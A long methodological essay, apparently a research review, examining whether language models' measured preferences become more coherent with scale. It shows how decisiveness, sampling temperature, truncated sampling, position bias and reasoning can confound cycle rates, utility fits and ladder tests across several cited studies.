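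The same problem affects another trend in the paper. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and measured how often each model named the option it had given the highest utility. This share rises with capability (r = 0.87) and exceeds 60% for the largest models. They interpreted the rise as a sign that more capable models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions. But if two models have the same ranking, the one that answers less randomly will name its top option more often.

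### How much of each trend could disappear

A partial correlation estimates how strongly two quantities are related when a third is held constant. If x is capability, y is a coherence score and z is decisiveness, it equals

(r(x,y) − r(x,z) r(y,z)) / √((1 − r(x,z)²)(1 − r(y,z)²)).

Mazeika and colleagues report the first two correlations but not r(y,z), the one between decisiveness and the coherence score. Without it, we can't calculate how much of the trends remains, but we can use the formula to find the values of r(y,z) that would remove them. The cycle trend would vanish if decisiveness and the logarithm of the cycle rate had a correlation of −0.90 (−0.787 divided by 0.873). The accuracy trend would vanish if decisiveness and accuracy had a correlation of 0.87.

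These correlations are high but plausible. Across the five rows of the table above, where only sharpness changes, the correlation between average confidence and the logarithm of the cycle rate is −0.94. The paper's larger models may therefore have fewer cycles only because they are sharper, or their rankings may really be better, and we can't tell which from the published correlations.

### Scale, post-training and the answer format

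Even if the ranking does improve, model size may not be the reason. Mazeika and colleagues describe the models as chat models, and the 28 open models listed in the appendix (the main text mentions 18) have names ending in "Chat", "Instruct" or similar labels. The list includes no base models. Comparing Llama 3.2 1B with Llama 3.1 405B therefore changes both the model's size and the effect of its post-training. Developers may post-train their larger models differently, or the same post-training may sharpen a larger model more.

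MMLU has a further drawback as a measure of capability here: like the preference test, it requires the model to answer with a letter. A small model that often fails to connect the letters with the options will do badly on MMLU and look indecisive and incoherent on the preference test, whatever it would prefer if it could use the format properly. Some of the rise in coherence may therefore come from a better ability to use the format.

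### A replication in which models had to do the task

Wang and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2026 on 20 newer models from ten providers. They measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmark results, so their results don't depend on MMLU. The models' scores on the index range from 12 (Llama 3.1 8B) to 57 (GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro).

In one experiment, each model chose which of two questions to answer. The researchers formed 900 pairs from 180 Quora questions and 20 synthetic ones, in ten categories. In another experiment, the model chose between two work tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. It had to name its choice on the first line and then begin the work. The researchers drew 720 pairs from 180 tasks and cut off the replies after 300 tokens, but the models did not know about the cutoff when they chose.

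Both preference strength and coherence rose with capability. On the Quora questions, the capability index had a correlation of 0.51 with preference strength (p = 0.02) and −0.67 with the logarithm of the cycle rate (p < 0.01). On GDPval, its correlation with strength was 0.55 (p < 0.01). The GDPval cycle rate also fell with six other measures of capability, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.63.

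Making the model carry out its choice answers the objection that a stated preference has no consequences. It doesn't remove the confound, since a model can still choose at random between tasks it then has to do. The cycle rate is calculated from sampled answers, apparently one per pair, so it falls as the model follows a ranking more deterministically.

Wang and colleagues never hold strength constant in their analyses, but their published correlations limit what such an analysis could find. On the Quora questions, capability is more closely related to the cycle rate than to strength. So whatever the unreported correlation between strength and the cycle rate is, the correlation between capability and the cycle rate can't fall to zero when strength is held constant. At its weakest, it would be about −0.5. This bound is better evidence for a real gain in coherence than anything in the original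 study.

The result depends on the choice of index, however. With ratings from LMArena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, the correlations are −0.70 for the cycle rate and 0.76 for strength. With accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, they are −0.82 and 0.84. With either index, the cycle trend could disappear entirely once strength was held constant.

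Wang and colleagues' measure of strength also differs from sharpness. It is the average distance from 50-50 of the probabilities in a fitted Bradley-Terry model, not of the observed choices. A language model that always made the same cyclic choices among three options would have equal fitted utilities and so a strength of zero. A low score can therefore mean either random answers or consistent answers that follow no ranking, and one answer per pair isn't enough to tell which. Controlling for this measure might remove some real differences in coherence along with the differences in sharpness.

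### Models that favour a position

Position bias also complicates the replication. The researchers randomized which option came first, so a model that always chose the first option would produce cycles about 25% of the time. This effect is included in the cycle rate but not in the strength measure, so a fall in position bias could lower the cycle rate even if strength stayed the same.

Position bias is large in some models. On GDPval, the odds that Llama 3.3 70B chose the first of two equally attractive tasks were about 257 to 1. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models that would choose one position at least 76% of the time when the options were equally attractive. On the Quora questions, 14 models remained, and the correlation between capability and the cycle rate weakened to −0.60 (p = 0.02). The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, was −0.43 and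 no longer statistically significant (p = 0.13).

On GDPval, 13 models remained and the correlation dropped to −0.25 (p = 0.42). With so few models, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.70 to 0.35, so the filtered data are compatible with either a strong negative trend or no trend. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that weak models with strong position biases may have inflated the GDPval result.

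They nevertheless consider the unfiltered results more representative, arguing that intransitive choices are incoherent whether they come from position bias or from an inconsistent utility function. This is reasonable for somebody who wants to know how a model will behave, but less convincing as evidence about its ranking of tasks, because a model may rank most tasks consistently and still default to the first option when two tasks are close.

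The more capable models in the replication were also more likely to reason before choosing. The six highest-scoring models all did so, either always or adaptively, and none of the six lowest-scoring models did. Models that reasoned had much smaller position biases on average. In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment, reasoning raised sharpness in all four models tested. Some of the trend with capability may therefore be an effect of reasoning, which developers can switch on or off in many models without changing their size or training.

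### How later studies read a high fit

Researchers now often treat a high utility fit as a sign that a model has a coherent value ranking, as Zhou and Ackerman do with their mean held-out accuracy of 0.944. They are probably right that a ranking exists, but we can't tell from the accuracy alone how orderly it is. If the labels come from 20 answers each, 0.944 is about the best a perfect ranking could achieve at an average confidence of 80%. At 95% confidence, noisy labels would not explain about four percentage points of the error.

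A good fit also doesn't necessarily carry over to other behaviour. Wang and colleagues note that Zhou and Ackerman tried to use the preferences they had measured as incentives for better work and found no reliable effect. Findings on coherence also differ. Wang and colleagues cite concurrent work by Yamin and others (2026) that found only moderate internal coherence in revealed preferences.

### Which parts of the scaling claim survive

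Sharpening alone doesn't explain the evidence that capable models have mostly transitive preferences. It lowers the cycle rate to a few per cent only if nearly all triples already have a transitive majority ranking, and it can't raise accuracy on held-out pairs to 92% if the choices follow no order. Wang and colleagues' replication extends this evidence to newer models and to choices with consequences.

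Agreement between models also suggests that larger models' preferences are not only sharper. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of more capable models are more similar, and suggested that overlapping pretraining data is the cause. In the replication by Wang and colleagues, the median rank correlation between two models' preferences over the ten question categories was 0.79. Sharpening widens the gaps in each model's preferences but can't make two unrelated rankings agree. The trend towards greater agreement among more capable models is less certain, because more random answers add error to the estimated utilities and make the least decisive models look less alike than they are.

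It is still unclear whether coherence itself increases with scale. Neither study compares models at equal sharpness or against a perfectly ranked model of the same sharpness, so Premise 3 holds for both. In the original study, sharper choices could explain the whole trend in cycles and a large part of the trend in accuracy. The Quora results give some evidence that the ranking also improves, but position bias and reasoning could also have produced those results.

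The weakest models are the hardest to judge. When a model's choices are close to 60-40, its cycle rate is nearly the same whether its majority choices follow a ranking or form cycles. A high rate is therefore little evidence of whether the model lacks a ranking or follows one loosely, and without knowing which, we cannot tell whether larger models acquired a ranking that smaller ones lack.

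## Base and post-trained models on the same preference tests

A base model and its post-trained version have the same size and pretraining, so comparing them isolates the effect of post-training better than comparing small models with large ones. The published comparisons conflict. In choices between gambles, only post-trained models violated transitivity, but when the options were graded versions of the same outcome, a base model did far worse than its post-trained version. Part of this conflict comes from the tests themselves, because the graded test penalizes indecisive models much more than the gamble test does.

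### Ten Llama models choosing between gambles

*Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* tested six Llama 2 models and four Llama 3 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, half of them base models and half their chat or instruct versions. The researchers took five sets of five gambles from experiments on people, three of them from Tversky's. In a typical question, the model chooses between a 7/24 chance of winning 5.00 and an 8/24 chance of winning 4.75. Each model saw every pair in both orders, in six formats (such as chances given as fractions or percentages) and with ten random seeds, for a total of 60,000 answers across the ten models. Some base models rambled when they could answer freely, and one wrote that it chose gamble 1, then gamble 2, then neither. The researchers therefore limited every model to one token after the words "I choose Gamble".

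The researchers pooled the two presentation orders, which gave 20 answers per pair, and calculated two Bayes factors for each model, gamble set and format. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. The first compared weak stochastic transitivity with an unconstrained hypothesis that allows any choice probabilities. The second compared the mixture model, in which the chooser draws a ranking at random for each answer, with the same unconstrained hypothesis. A factor above 3.16 counted as substantial evidence for transitivity, and one below 0.316 counted as a violation.

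Only 11 of the 600 factors indicated violations, ten of the mixture model and one of weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from chat or instruct models, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six came from the one format that combined percentages with a dollar sign, so the wording of the question also mattered. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may be responsible, perhaps because it makes a model's answers to the same question more variable.

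### Why indecisive models pass

The unconstrained hypothesis starts by treating all sets of choice probabilities as equally likely. Each transitive hypothesis does the same but allows only the sets that meet its conditions. The Bayes factor then reduces to

(share of sets meeting the conditions, weighted by the data) / (share meeting them before any data).

For five gambles, the share before any data is 5% for the mixture model and 12% for weak stochastic transitivity. The weighted share can't exceed 100%, so the factor can't exceed 20 for the mixture model or about 8 for weak stochastic transitivity.

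Suppose a model flips a coin for every answer and splits 10-10 on all ten pairs. Given these data, each choice probability could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.3 and 0.7, and roughly 95% of the sets of probabilities in that range satisfy the mixture model. The Bayes factor for the mixture model is about 19, almost the maximum. Weak stochastic transitivity depends on which side of one half each probability falls, and even splits give no information about that. Of the 1,024 possible patterns of majorities, 120 follow a ranking, the same 12% as before, so the Bayes factor for weak stochastic transitivity is about 1, which is inconclusive.

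A model that follows a single ranking and gives 20 identical answers on every pair gets a Bayes factor of about 8, the maximum, for weak stochastic transitivity, but only about 2, which is inconclusive, for the mixture model. Twenty identical answers show that each pair's chance of a reversal is small, but not how these chances compare, and the mixture model restricts how they compare. In any one triple, about a quarter of the possible combinations of small chances break the triangle inequality. Five gambles contain ten triples, so only about a tenth of the combinations satisfy all the conditions.

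The comparison between the two transitive hypotheses therefore partly measures how decisive a model is. In the experiment, the base models' answers consistently favoured the mixture model, and only Llama 3 70B Instruct's answers generally favoured weak stochastic transitivity. We would expect this if the base models' pooled answers were close to evenly split and the largest instruct model was decisive. The result doesn't fit well with the suggestion that fine-tuning made the answers more variable.

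The paper doesn't report the choice probabilities that would confirm this reading, though it links to the experiment's code. Even splits could also come from position bias, since a model that always picks gamble 1 produces exact ties when the two orders are pooled. The experiment also reset the random seed before every question, using the same list of ten seeds (one appears twice). If a given seed always produced the same random draw, a model unaffected by the content of the gambles would pick the same position in every question with that seed, and pooling would again give exact ties.

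The violations in Llama 3 8B Instruct may still be real, and the failure of weak stochastic transitivity is evidence of a majority cycle. But if the base version of the same model had the same cycle with majorities of 52%, 20 answers per pair would rarely reveal it. We therefore can't determine from the number of violations whether post-training introduced the inconsistency or only exposed it.

### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

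In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested coherence by making outcomes gradually better. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote three worse and three better versions of each, forming a seven-step ladder. In one ladder, a person feels a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes at step one, is happy at step four (the original outcome), and feels the most intense happiness of their life at step seven.

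Fifteen post-trained configurations chose the better outcome 97.3% of the time on average when directly comparing steps of the same ladder of outcomes. A harder test compares every step with a fixed alternative, such as saving one alligator from death. A coherent model should choose a better step over the alternative at least as often as it chooses a worse one. A model's preferences form a cycle if it prefers step four to step three, step three to saving the alligator, and saving the alligator to step four.

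Each ladder was compared with 30 fixed alternatives, which gives 3,000 seven-point curves per model. A curve passes the main test, strict monotonicity, if the share of answers choosing the ladder outcome never falls from one step to the next, so ties pass. Each point comes from 20 trials at a temperature of zero, ten in each presentation order. On average, 59.5% of curves passed. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, at 80.1%, and GLM-4.5 Base, the only base model, had the lowest, at 10.1%.

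GLM-4.5 Hybrid, the post-trained version, passed far more often, but the other scores give a different picture:

| Score | Base | Hybrid, reasoning off | Hybrid, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves that never fall | 10.1% | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Fit of the closest one-directional curve (R²) | 0.964 | 0.957 | 0.955 |
| Curves with a significant upward trend | 87.4% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Ladders on which the step helps to predict choices | 99% | 98% | 93% |
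| Accuracy of those predictions (AUC) | 0.794 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| The same with the steps shuffled | 0.592 | 0.698 | 0.693 |

The base model ranks first on three of these measures and last on two, not counting the shuffled AUC in the bottom row, which is only a baseline. At least 77% of its curves have a significant upward trend but also fall at some point. According to an appendix, the base model's trend runs in the wrong direction, but this can't be true of most of its curves because the trend test counts only upward trends.

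AUC is the chance that the fitted prediction is higher for a random trial in which the model picked the ladder outcome than for one in which it picked the alternative. It tends to be higher when the model's choices are more decisive. If a model's choice probabilities rose evenly from 0.35 to 0.65, even perfect predictions would have an AUC of only about 0.61. Using the true step rather than a shuffled one raises the AUC by 0.20 for the base model and by 0.24 and 0.26 for the Hybrid, so the steps improve prediction almost as much for the base model.

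Ajayi and colleagues report that AUC and strict monotonicity correlate at 0.81 across the 16 configurations, which could partly reflect how decisive each model is. The correlation between strict monotonicity and the share of curves that trend upward, calculated from their published figures, is about −0.54.

### What noise does to a perfect ladder

A model can have perfectly ordered preferences and still fail this test because of sampling noise. Suppose its true probability of choosing the ladder outcome rises evenly from 0.35 at step one to 0.65 at step seven, with 20 independent answers at each step. The observed share would fall between any two neighbouring steps about 32% of the time, and a curve fails if the share falls in even one of the six comparisons. Only about 4% of curves would pass, although about 77% would show a significant upward trend. GLM-4.5 Base produced a similar combination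 of few passes and many significant upward trends.

If every log-odds gap in this example were ten times as large, the probabilities would range from 0.002 to 0.998 and about 88% of the curves would pass.

The example may not describe GLM-4.5 Base exactly. Ajayi and colleagues scored the base model from its log-probabilities, but they don't explain how they turned these into the trial counts that the trend test needs. If they used the probabilities directly, there would be no sampling noise. One-directional curves fit the base model's results closely (R² = 0.964), which also suggests there was none, because noise from 20 answers per step would lower the R² in the example to roughly 0.75. The base model's dips are evidently small compared with the overall rise.

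In that case the comparison with the Hybrid has a different flaw. At a temperature of zero, a post-trained model should give practically the same answer in all ten trials of a given presentation order. The observed share will then usually be 0, one half or 1, and small dips in the underlying probabilities will show up as ties. Suppose a model's exact probabilities of accepting at the seven steps are 0.40, 0.44, 0.43, 0.52, 0.56, 0.55 and 0.62 in both orders. This curve falls twice, so it fails. At a temperature of zero, the same model rejects the first three steps every time and accepts the other four every time, so it passes.

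Because ties are allowed, curves that show no response to the ladder also pass. A model scores one half at every step if it always picks the first option, and zero if it always prefers the alternative. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the most monotonic curves but the fewest with a significant upward trend (58.0%), so at least 22% of its curves passed without such a trend. The researchers note that its curves are unusually flat. Some of these flat curves may be reasonable, since a model can value the alternative more than any version of the ladder outcome, but they provide little evidence that it values the steps in the right order.

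However, near-deterministic answers don't guarantee a good score. GPT-5.4-Nano without reasoning also answered at a temperature of zero, and only 25.3% of its curves passed. If a model's answers were fixed but arbitrary, and the same in both orders, 8 of the 128 possible patterns would pass, or about 6%. The post-trained models' scores of 25% to 80% therefore show that their answers depend on the ladders. The falls in their failed curves are also harder to attribute to sampling noise than the falls in the base model's curves.

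Ajayi and colleagues define two checks for noise but don't tabulate the results. The first resamples the answers at each step from the observed shares and treats a curve's falls as genuine if fewer than half of the resampled curves are monotonic. This would wrongly classify an indecisive model's random falls as genuine. Even if the observed shares exactly matched the true probabilities in the example, only about 4% of the resampled curves would be monotonic. The second check counts a fall only when the confidence intervals of neighbouring steps don't overlap, which is safer but will miss most real falls in an indecisive model. A simulated benchmark like the one for cycles in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* could avoid both problems. It would use a rising curve for each ladder instead of a ranking, with as many answers per step as in the real data.

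The researchers also argue against noise by noting that models did worse on personal freedom and religion than on life and species, when noisy preferences, they say, would have spread the failures evenly. I don't think noise would necessarily do that. It causes more falls when the steps are close in value or when the ladder outcome and the alternative are nearly tied, and categories can easily differ in both respects. The samples are also small, with three ladders on personal freedom, four on life and species, and only one on religion.

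The selection of ladders may also have favoured post-trained models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the versions of each outcome, and the researchers kept only the 100 of 146 ladders that GPT-5.5 put in the intended order. A base model may order some outcomes differently without being incoherent. Comparing the steps directly would show whether it does, but the paper has these results for every model except GLM-4.5 Base, for which the necessary hardware was unavailable.

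### Size and reasoning on the ladder test

The ladder results are evidence against the claim that coherence grows with scale. Without reasoning, strict monotonicity rose from 25.3% in GPT-5.4-Nano to 54.1% in GPT-5.4-Mini but was 41.3% in the full GPT-5.4. Ajayi and colleagues speculate that distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, may make the smaller model more coherent.

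Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models, by 33, 20 and 17 percentage points, and the smallest model with reasoning scored higher than the largest without it. Reasoning also reduced the share of curves with a significant upward trend in all three, from 86.1% to 76.8% in the smallest. More flat curves would produce both changes. Reasoning may also have improved the ordering, since the AUC rose in each model, though more decisive choices also raise AUC. In GLM-4.5 Hybrid, reasoning lowered strict monotonicity by nearly nine points.

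### One persona or many

The project's website, also titled *Incoherent Values?*, gives a different explanation for the base model's low score. It describes a base model as a superposition of many possible personas that post-training selects among, and calls the GLM-4.5 result strong support for this view. A base model has learned to continue text by all sorts of people, so its answers plausibly reflect many different sets of values.

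But a mixture of coherent personas would not alone produce falling curves. Suppose one persona accepts the ladder outcome from step two upwards, another from step five upwards, and a third never accepts it. Each persona's curve rises or stays level, so their average does too if the proportions are fixed. For the average to fall, the proportions must change from step to step, or some personas must prefer the worse version. The proportions might well change, because the wording of a step could suggest a different kind of speaker. But this explanation is more specific than the claim on the website, and the ladder scores don't test it.

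The simplest next step would be to score both versions of GLM-4.5 the same way. Its weights are public, so researchers could read exact probabilities from both the base model and the Hybrid, or take only the preferred answer from each. If the gap mostly disappeared, the difference in scoring would explain most of it. If the Hybrid still had far fewer falls, post-training would have made its preferences more orderly, whether by selecting a persona or in some other way.

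To separate personas from ordinary noise, researchers need to look at several answers together. If a base model adopts one persona for the length of a text, its answers within that text should be correlated. For example, a persona that chooses the happy person over the alligator should also tend to favour people over animals in the next question. Independent noise would not produce this correlation. Finding it would not be conclusive, however, because a model may also copy the pattern of its earlier answers. Researchers could instead describe a particular character at the start of the prompt. If shifting personas cause the falls, a fixed character should reduce them even when the model is no more decisive.

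Chawla and colleagues vary the wording, the presentation order and the labels of the options, and then compare one noisy ranking with a mixture of several. Applying this method to a base model and its post-trained version could show whether post-training reduces the number of rankings or keeps the same rankings with less noise.

### Decisiveness after further training

Nutter and colleagues study what happens to preferences when developers train a model on invented documents to give it a new belief or trait. Researchers usually do this to an already post-trained model. Nutter and colleagues instead propose grafting, in which they train the base model on the documents and then add the resulting weight changes to the post-trained model.

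They measure preference coherence by decisiveness, calculated from a Thurstonian model with the same noise for every item, fitted to 12,500 comparisons among 500 items. The scores below are out of 100. The OLMo figures for ordinary training cover documents added at three stages of post-training.

| Model | Before the documents | Ordinary training | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
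| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.7 | 56.8 | 63.4 |
| OLMo-3-32B Instruct | 61.3 | 31.9 to 44.2 | 63.4 |
| OLMo-3-32B Think | 33.2 | 18.0 to 21.6 | 35.3 |

Grafting clearly preserves more decisiveness than ordinary training, but it is unclear whether it also preserves a better ranking. If the utilities are roughly normally distributed, shrinking every gap in Qwen3-14B to about a third of its size would produce the whole drop from 65.3 to 33.4 without reversing any preferences. A partial loss of order could also produce the drop, because the fitted utilities move closer together when the choices contradict each other.

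The appendix also defines a sampled cycle rate over 1,000 triples, which could in principle reveal a loss of order, but the paper's reported coherence results use decisiveness. The cycle rate is also limited because Nutter and colleagues build each triple from items that are consecutive in the fitted ranking. If this means immediate neighbours among 500 items, the fitted model would predict a choice probability of about 50.2% for a typical pair in Qwen3-14B, and even a perfect ranking would produce cycles almost 25% of the time. Halving the sharpness would barely change that rate. Triples spread across the ranking would be more informative.

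The study has no preference score for a base model, but it does compare different kinds of post-training. OLMo 3 Instruct and OLMo 3 Think share a checkpoint from before post-training, yet Instruct is almost twice as decisive. The researchers read the answers from next-token probabilities without letting the models reason, so Think's preferences might be much more decisive after reasoning. They also suspect that Think's chat format disturbs a similar test of its beliefs.

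The contrast is sharper for a control model in the same study, which the researchers made by training Qwen3-14B-Base on a small sample of educational web text and then on 200,000 examples of instruction-following, science and software engineering. Its decisiveness was 17.6, compared with 65.3 for the developers' own post-trained version of the same base model. More extensive post-training goes with much more decisive choices here, as premise 1 predicts. Some of the difference may come from position bias, since the options in each comparison appear in random order. The control model also follows instructions much less reliably, scoring 45.3 on a standard test against about 82 for the developers' version, so some of its indecision may come from difficulty with the task.

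## Temperature, number of samples and presentation order

The sampling temperature, the number of answers sampled per question and the order of the options all affect the choice probabilities that researchers record. Depending on these settings, the same model can look decisive, erratic or indifferent.

### What the temperature leaves in the data

For one-letter answers, temperature divides every log-odds gap by the same number, so lowering it from 1 to 0.7 raises a 60% choice to 64%, and lowering it to 0.1 raises the same choice to 98%. At temperature zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring reply, so repeating a question gives the same answer, apart from small irregularities in how companies run hosted models.

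At a temperature of zero, the 60% model and the 99% model of the opening example would give identical answers. A single answer shows which option is more probable, with almost no sampling error, so this setting is an efficient way to look for majority cycles. But it doesn't show how much more probable that option is.

Deterministic answers can still contradict one another. *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, part of the documentation for the PrefGraph software package, describes tests of GPT-4o mini on five kinds of office decision, such as screening job applications. In each case, the model chose from 15 menus of two or three actions, and the case counted as consistent if one strict ranking could explain all 15 choices. At a temperature of zero, between 74% and 92% of cases were consistent, depending on the kind of decision. In one inconsistent case, the model preferred a phone interview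 to putting the applicant on hold, but chose the hold when rejection was added to the menu. Even at a temperature of 0.7, only 8% to 12% of menus produced more than one answer in 20 repetitions, so noise is unlikely to explain most of the contradictions.

Sharp choices are also hard to measure by sampling. If a model picks x 99.9% of the time, a set of 20 answers will be all x about 98% of the time. If it picks x only 86% of the time, that will still happen about 5% of the time, so 20 identical answers are consistent with any log-odds gap of about 1.8 or more. Raising the temperature can recover some of this information. At a temperature of 2, the 99.9% choice becomes a 97% choice, and 20 answers will include at least one y nearly half the time. The model will also give more replies that are neither letter, but discarding them doesn't change the odds between the two letters.

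Small samples also make choices look less random than they are. Ten flips of a fair coin have a measured entropy of 0.92 bits on average instead of 1 bit, because chance produces uneven splits such as 6-4. Researchers who compare the entropy of two models should therefore use the same number of answers from each.

### A robustness check that ignores scale

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether their results depend on temperature. They fitted utilities to the answers of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini at several temperatures. For both models, the mean utilities at different temperatures had correlations above 0.99.

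Correlation ignores scale, so utilities of 0, 1 and 2 correlate perfectly with utilities of 0, 10 and 20. If the differences are log-odds, the first set predicts that the higher of two neighbouring options will be chosen 73% of the time, while the second predicts that it will almost always be chosen. In the Thurstonian model that Mazeika's group used, predictions depend on the means relative to the standard deviations. A change in temperature could therefore appear entirely in the standard deviations, which the check did not compare.

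The check is good evidence that the order of the options, and roughly their relative spacing, stays the same across temperatures, but it can't show that decisiveness, cycle rates or accuracy do. In the earlier benchmark of a perfect ranking with normal noise, a model with an average confidence of 90% has a cycle rate of 2.6%. Halving its sharpness lowers the confidence to 82% and triples the cycle rate to 7.8%, even though the true utilities before and after the halving correlate perfectly.

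Mazeika and colleagues also varied the number of answers per prompt, and GPT-4o's fitted means were more sensitive to this than to temperature. Near-deterministic choices could explain why. With few answers, the answers to most pairs are unanimous, so the data contain little information about the distances between options. More answers add occasional minority choices, which change the fitted distances.

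### Truncated sampling

Top-p, another common setting, can make some choices deterministic while leaving others unchanged. With top-p at 0.9, the software keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches 90%, discards the rest and rescales what remains. If a model gives x a probability of 91%, y never appears, but at 89% both options are kept and their probabilities don't change. Two models with nearly identical preferences could therefore have measured choice probabilities of 100% and 89%.

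In the opening example, this setting would lower the sharper model's cycle rate from 1% to zero and leave the other model's at 24%. Unlike a change of temperature, it also can't be reversed afterwards, because discarded options never appear in the answers. A related setting, top-k, keeps a fixed number of tokens, and a top-k of 1 has the same effect as a temperature of zero. Researchers should switch both settings off for preference tests.

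### What commercial interfaces allow

Researchers no longer control these settings on several of the strongest commercial models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove temperature, top-p and requests for log-probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k, and some values cause an error. Developers also cannot turn off reasoning in either model.

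Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite accept a temperature setting but ignore it, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). A researcher who set the temperature to zero would see no error message and might report results for a setting that the model never used.

Access to log-probabilities has also narrowed. Google introduced them for Gemini on Vertex AI in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*). A year later, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why the newer models did not return them, and was told that this was intended for all the 3.x models (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*).

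These limits affect which models researchers can study. Wasson and colleagues left out Claude because it provides no token probabilities, and they tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model that does. They ran all five models without reasoning. Researchers can still read every score and choose every setting with open-weight models, but with the most capable closed models they often have to sample complete responses at settings the developer has fixed.

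### Models that reason before they answer

Log-probabilities are of limited use for a reasoning model because the text before the answer has usually settled the choice. Suppose a model's reasoning favours x in 60% of its responses and y in the rest, and the model then writes the matching letter with 99.9% probability. The entropy of the final token is about 0.01 bits, while the entropy of the choice is 0.97 bits. A researcher who read the probability of the final letter from one response would mistake a nearly undecided model for an almost deterministic one.

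The entropy of the choice equals the average entropy of the final token once the reasoning is fixed, plus the mutual information between the reasoning and the choice. Nearly all the randomness can be in the second term, and detecting it requires sampling new responses, each with its own reasoning.

Lowering the temperature doesn't simply sharpen these models' choices either, because it affects every token of the reasoning. Suppose a model can start its reasoning from three considerations, the first of which leads it to pick x and the other two to pick y. At a temperature of 1, it starts from the first 40% of the time and from each of the others 30% of the time, so it picks y in 60% of responses. At 0.25, it starts from the first much more often and picks x in 61% of responses. Lowering the temperature has reversed the majority choice, which can't happen when the model answers with just one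 letter.

### Choosing by position

A deterministic model can still change its choice between two options when their order is reversed. When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it would prefer $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" whether option A was the money or the car. At $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car in both.

In pairs where the models had no clear favourite, GPT-4o tended to pick A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. Averaging over the two presentation orders turns such answers into a 50-50 choice, so a position-biased model has almost no entropy within each order but a full bit in the pooled data. Studies that report entropy or decisiveness therefore need to specify whether they measured it within each order or in the pooled data.

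This also affects the same study's reported trend in average confidence. Larger models chose by position less often, and weaker position bias raises the confidence score because the score is calculated from pooled answers. The trend therefore reflects both sharper preferences and weaker position bias.

To separate the two, let L₁ be the log-odds of choosing x when it comes first and L₂ the log-odds of choosing it when it comes second. Then

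preference gap = (L₁ + L₂)/2

position term = (L₁ − L₂)/2.

Swapping the options reverses the sign of the position term but does not change the preference gap. With exact probabilities, averaging the two choice probabilities favours the same option as averaging the two log-odds, but it can badly understate the strength of the preference. Suppose the preference gap is 0.5, which on its own would make the model pick x 62% of the time, and the position term is 2. The model then picks x 92% of the time when it comes first and 18% when it comes second, for an average of 55%.

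Sharpening brings this average closer to 50%. At a temperature of 0.5 it is 52%, and at 0.25 it is 50.1%, because the model increasingly picks the first option in both orders. If the preference gap is wider than the position term, sharpening moves the average towards 0% or 100% instead. Sharper models can therefore look more decisive on easy pairs and more indifferent on close ones, even if all their preference gaps grow by the same factor.

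### Indifference or a hidden preference

Mazeika and colleagues interpret these order effects as a learned way of expressing indifference. A model that has no preference but must answer A or B might always answer A, as a person filling in a questionnaire might. They support this interpretation by showing that averaging over both orders makes utilities fit held-out choices much better across a wide range of models. The car example is also consistent with it, since GPT-4o's choice follows the amount of money once the difference is large.

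But a bias towards A would produce the same evidence. Suppose GPT-4o slightly prefers $3,000 to the car, with a preference gap of 1, and has a position term of 5 in favour of A. It will answer A more than 98% of the time in either order. The pooled share for the money will be 51%, although without the bias it would be 73%. Much wider preference gaps at $1,000 and $10,000 would override the bias, as in the example. Averaging over the two orders would improve the held-out fit here too, because it mostly cancels an influence unrelated to the options.

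The better fit therefore shows that averaging is useful and that order effects are compatible with meaningful preferences. It doesn't show that the model is indifferent whenever it chooses by position, because averaging may record a weak preference as no preference.

Researchers could test this by improving one option slightly, as described earlier. If GPT-4o answers A in both orders at $3,000 and also at $4,000, but prefers $4,000 to $3,000 when asked directly, it can't be indifferent in the usual sense. The remaining explanations would be position bias or an inability to compare the options, and the log-odds can help distinguish them. If position bias is the cause, the preference gap should grow steadily with the amount of money, even while the model always answers A. If the model can't compare the options, the gap may stay flat.

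### What averaging does to moral rankings

The moral comparisons that Wasson and colleagues collected show that presentation order can greatly affect a model's choices. Their 60 sets of choices come from five models, each tested at six levels of severity in both orders.

Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity (87%). In eight of them, it changed whether the choices passed the lenient test. GPT-5.2 was the most stable model, with the same result in both orders at three of the six severity levels. For Llama 4, Gemini and Grok, the two orders gave different results at every level.

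At the fourth severity level, Grok's choices followed a ranking in each presentation order, but the second ranking was almost the reverse of the first. Violations of physical care, such as deliberately running over a squirrel, went from the worst to the second least bad. Of the 21 pairs, 18 are reversed between the two published rankings. In those pairs, Grok favoured the option in the same position both times, whatever it described.

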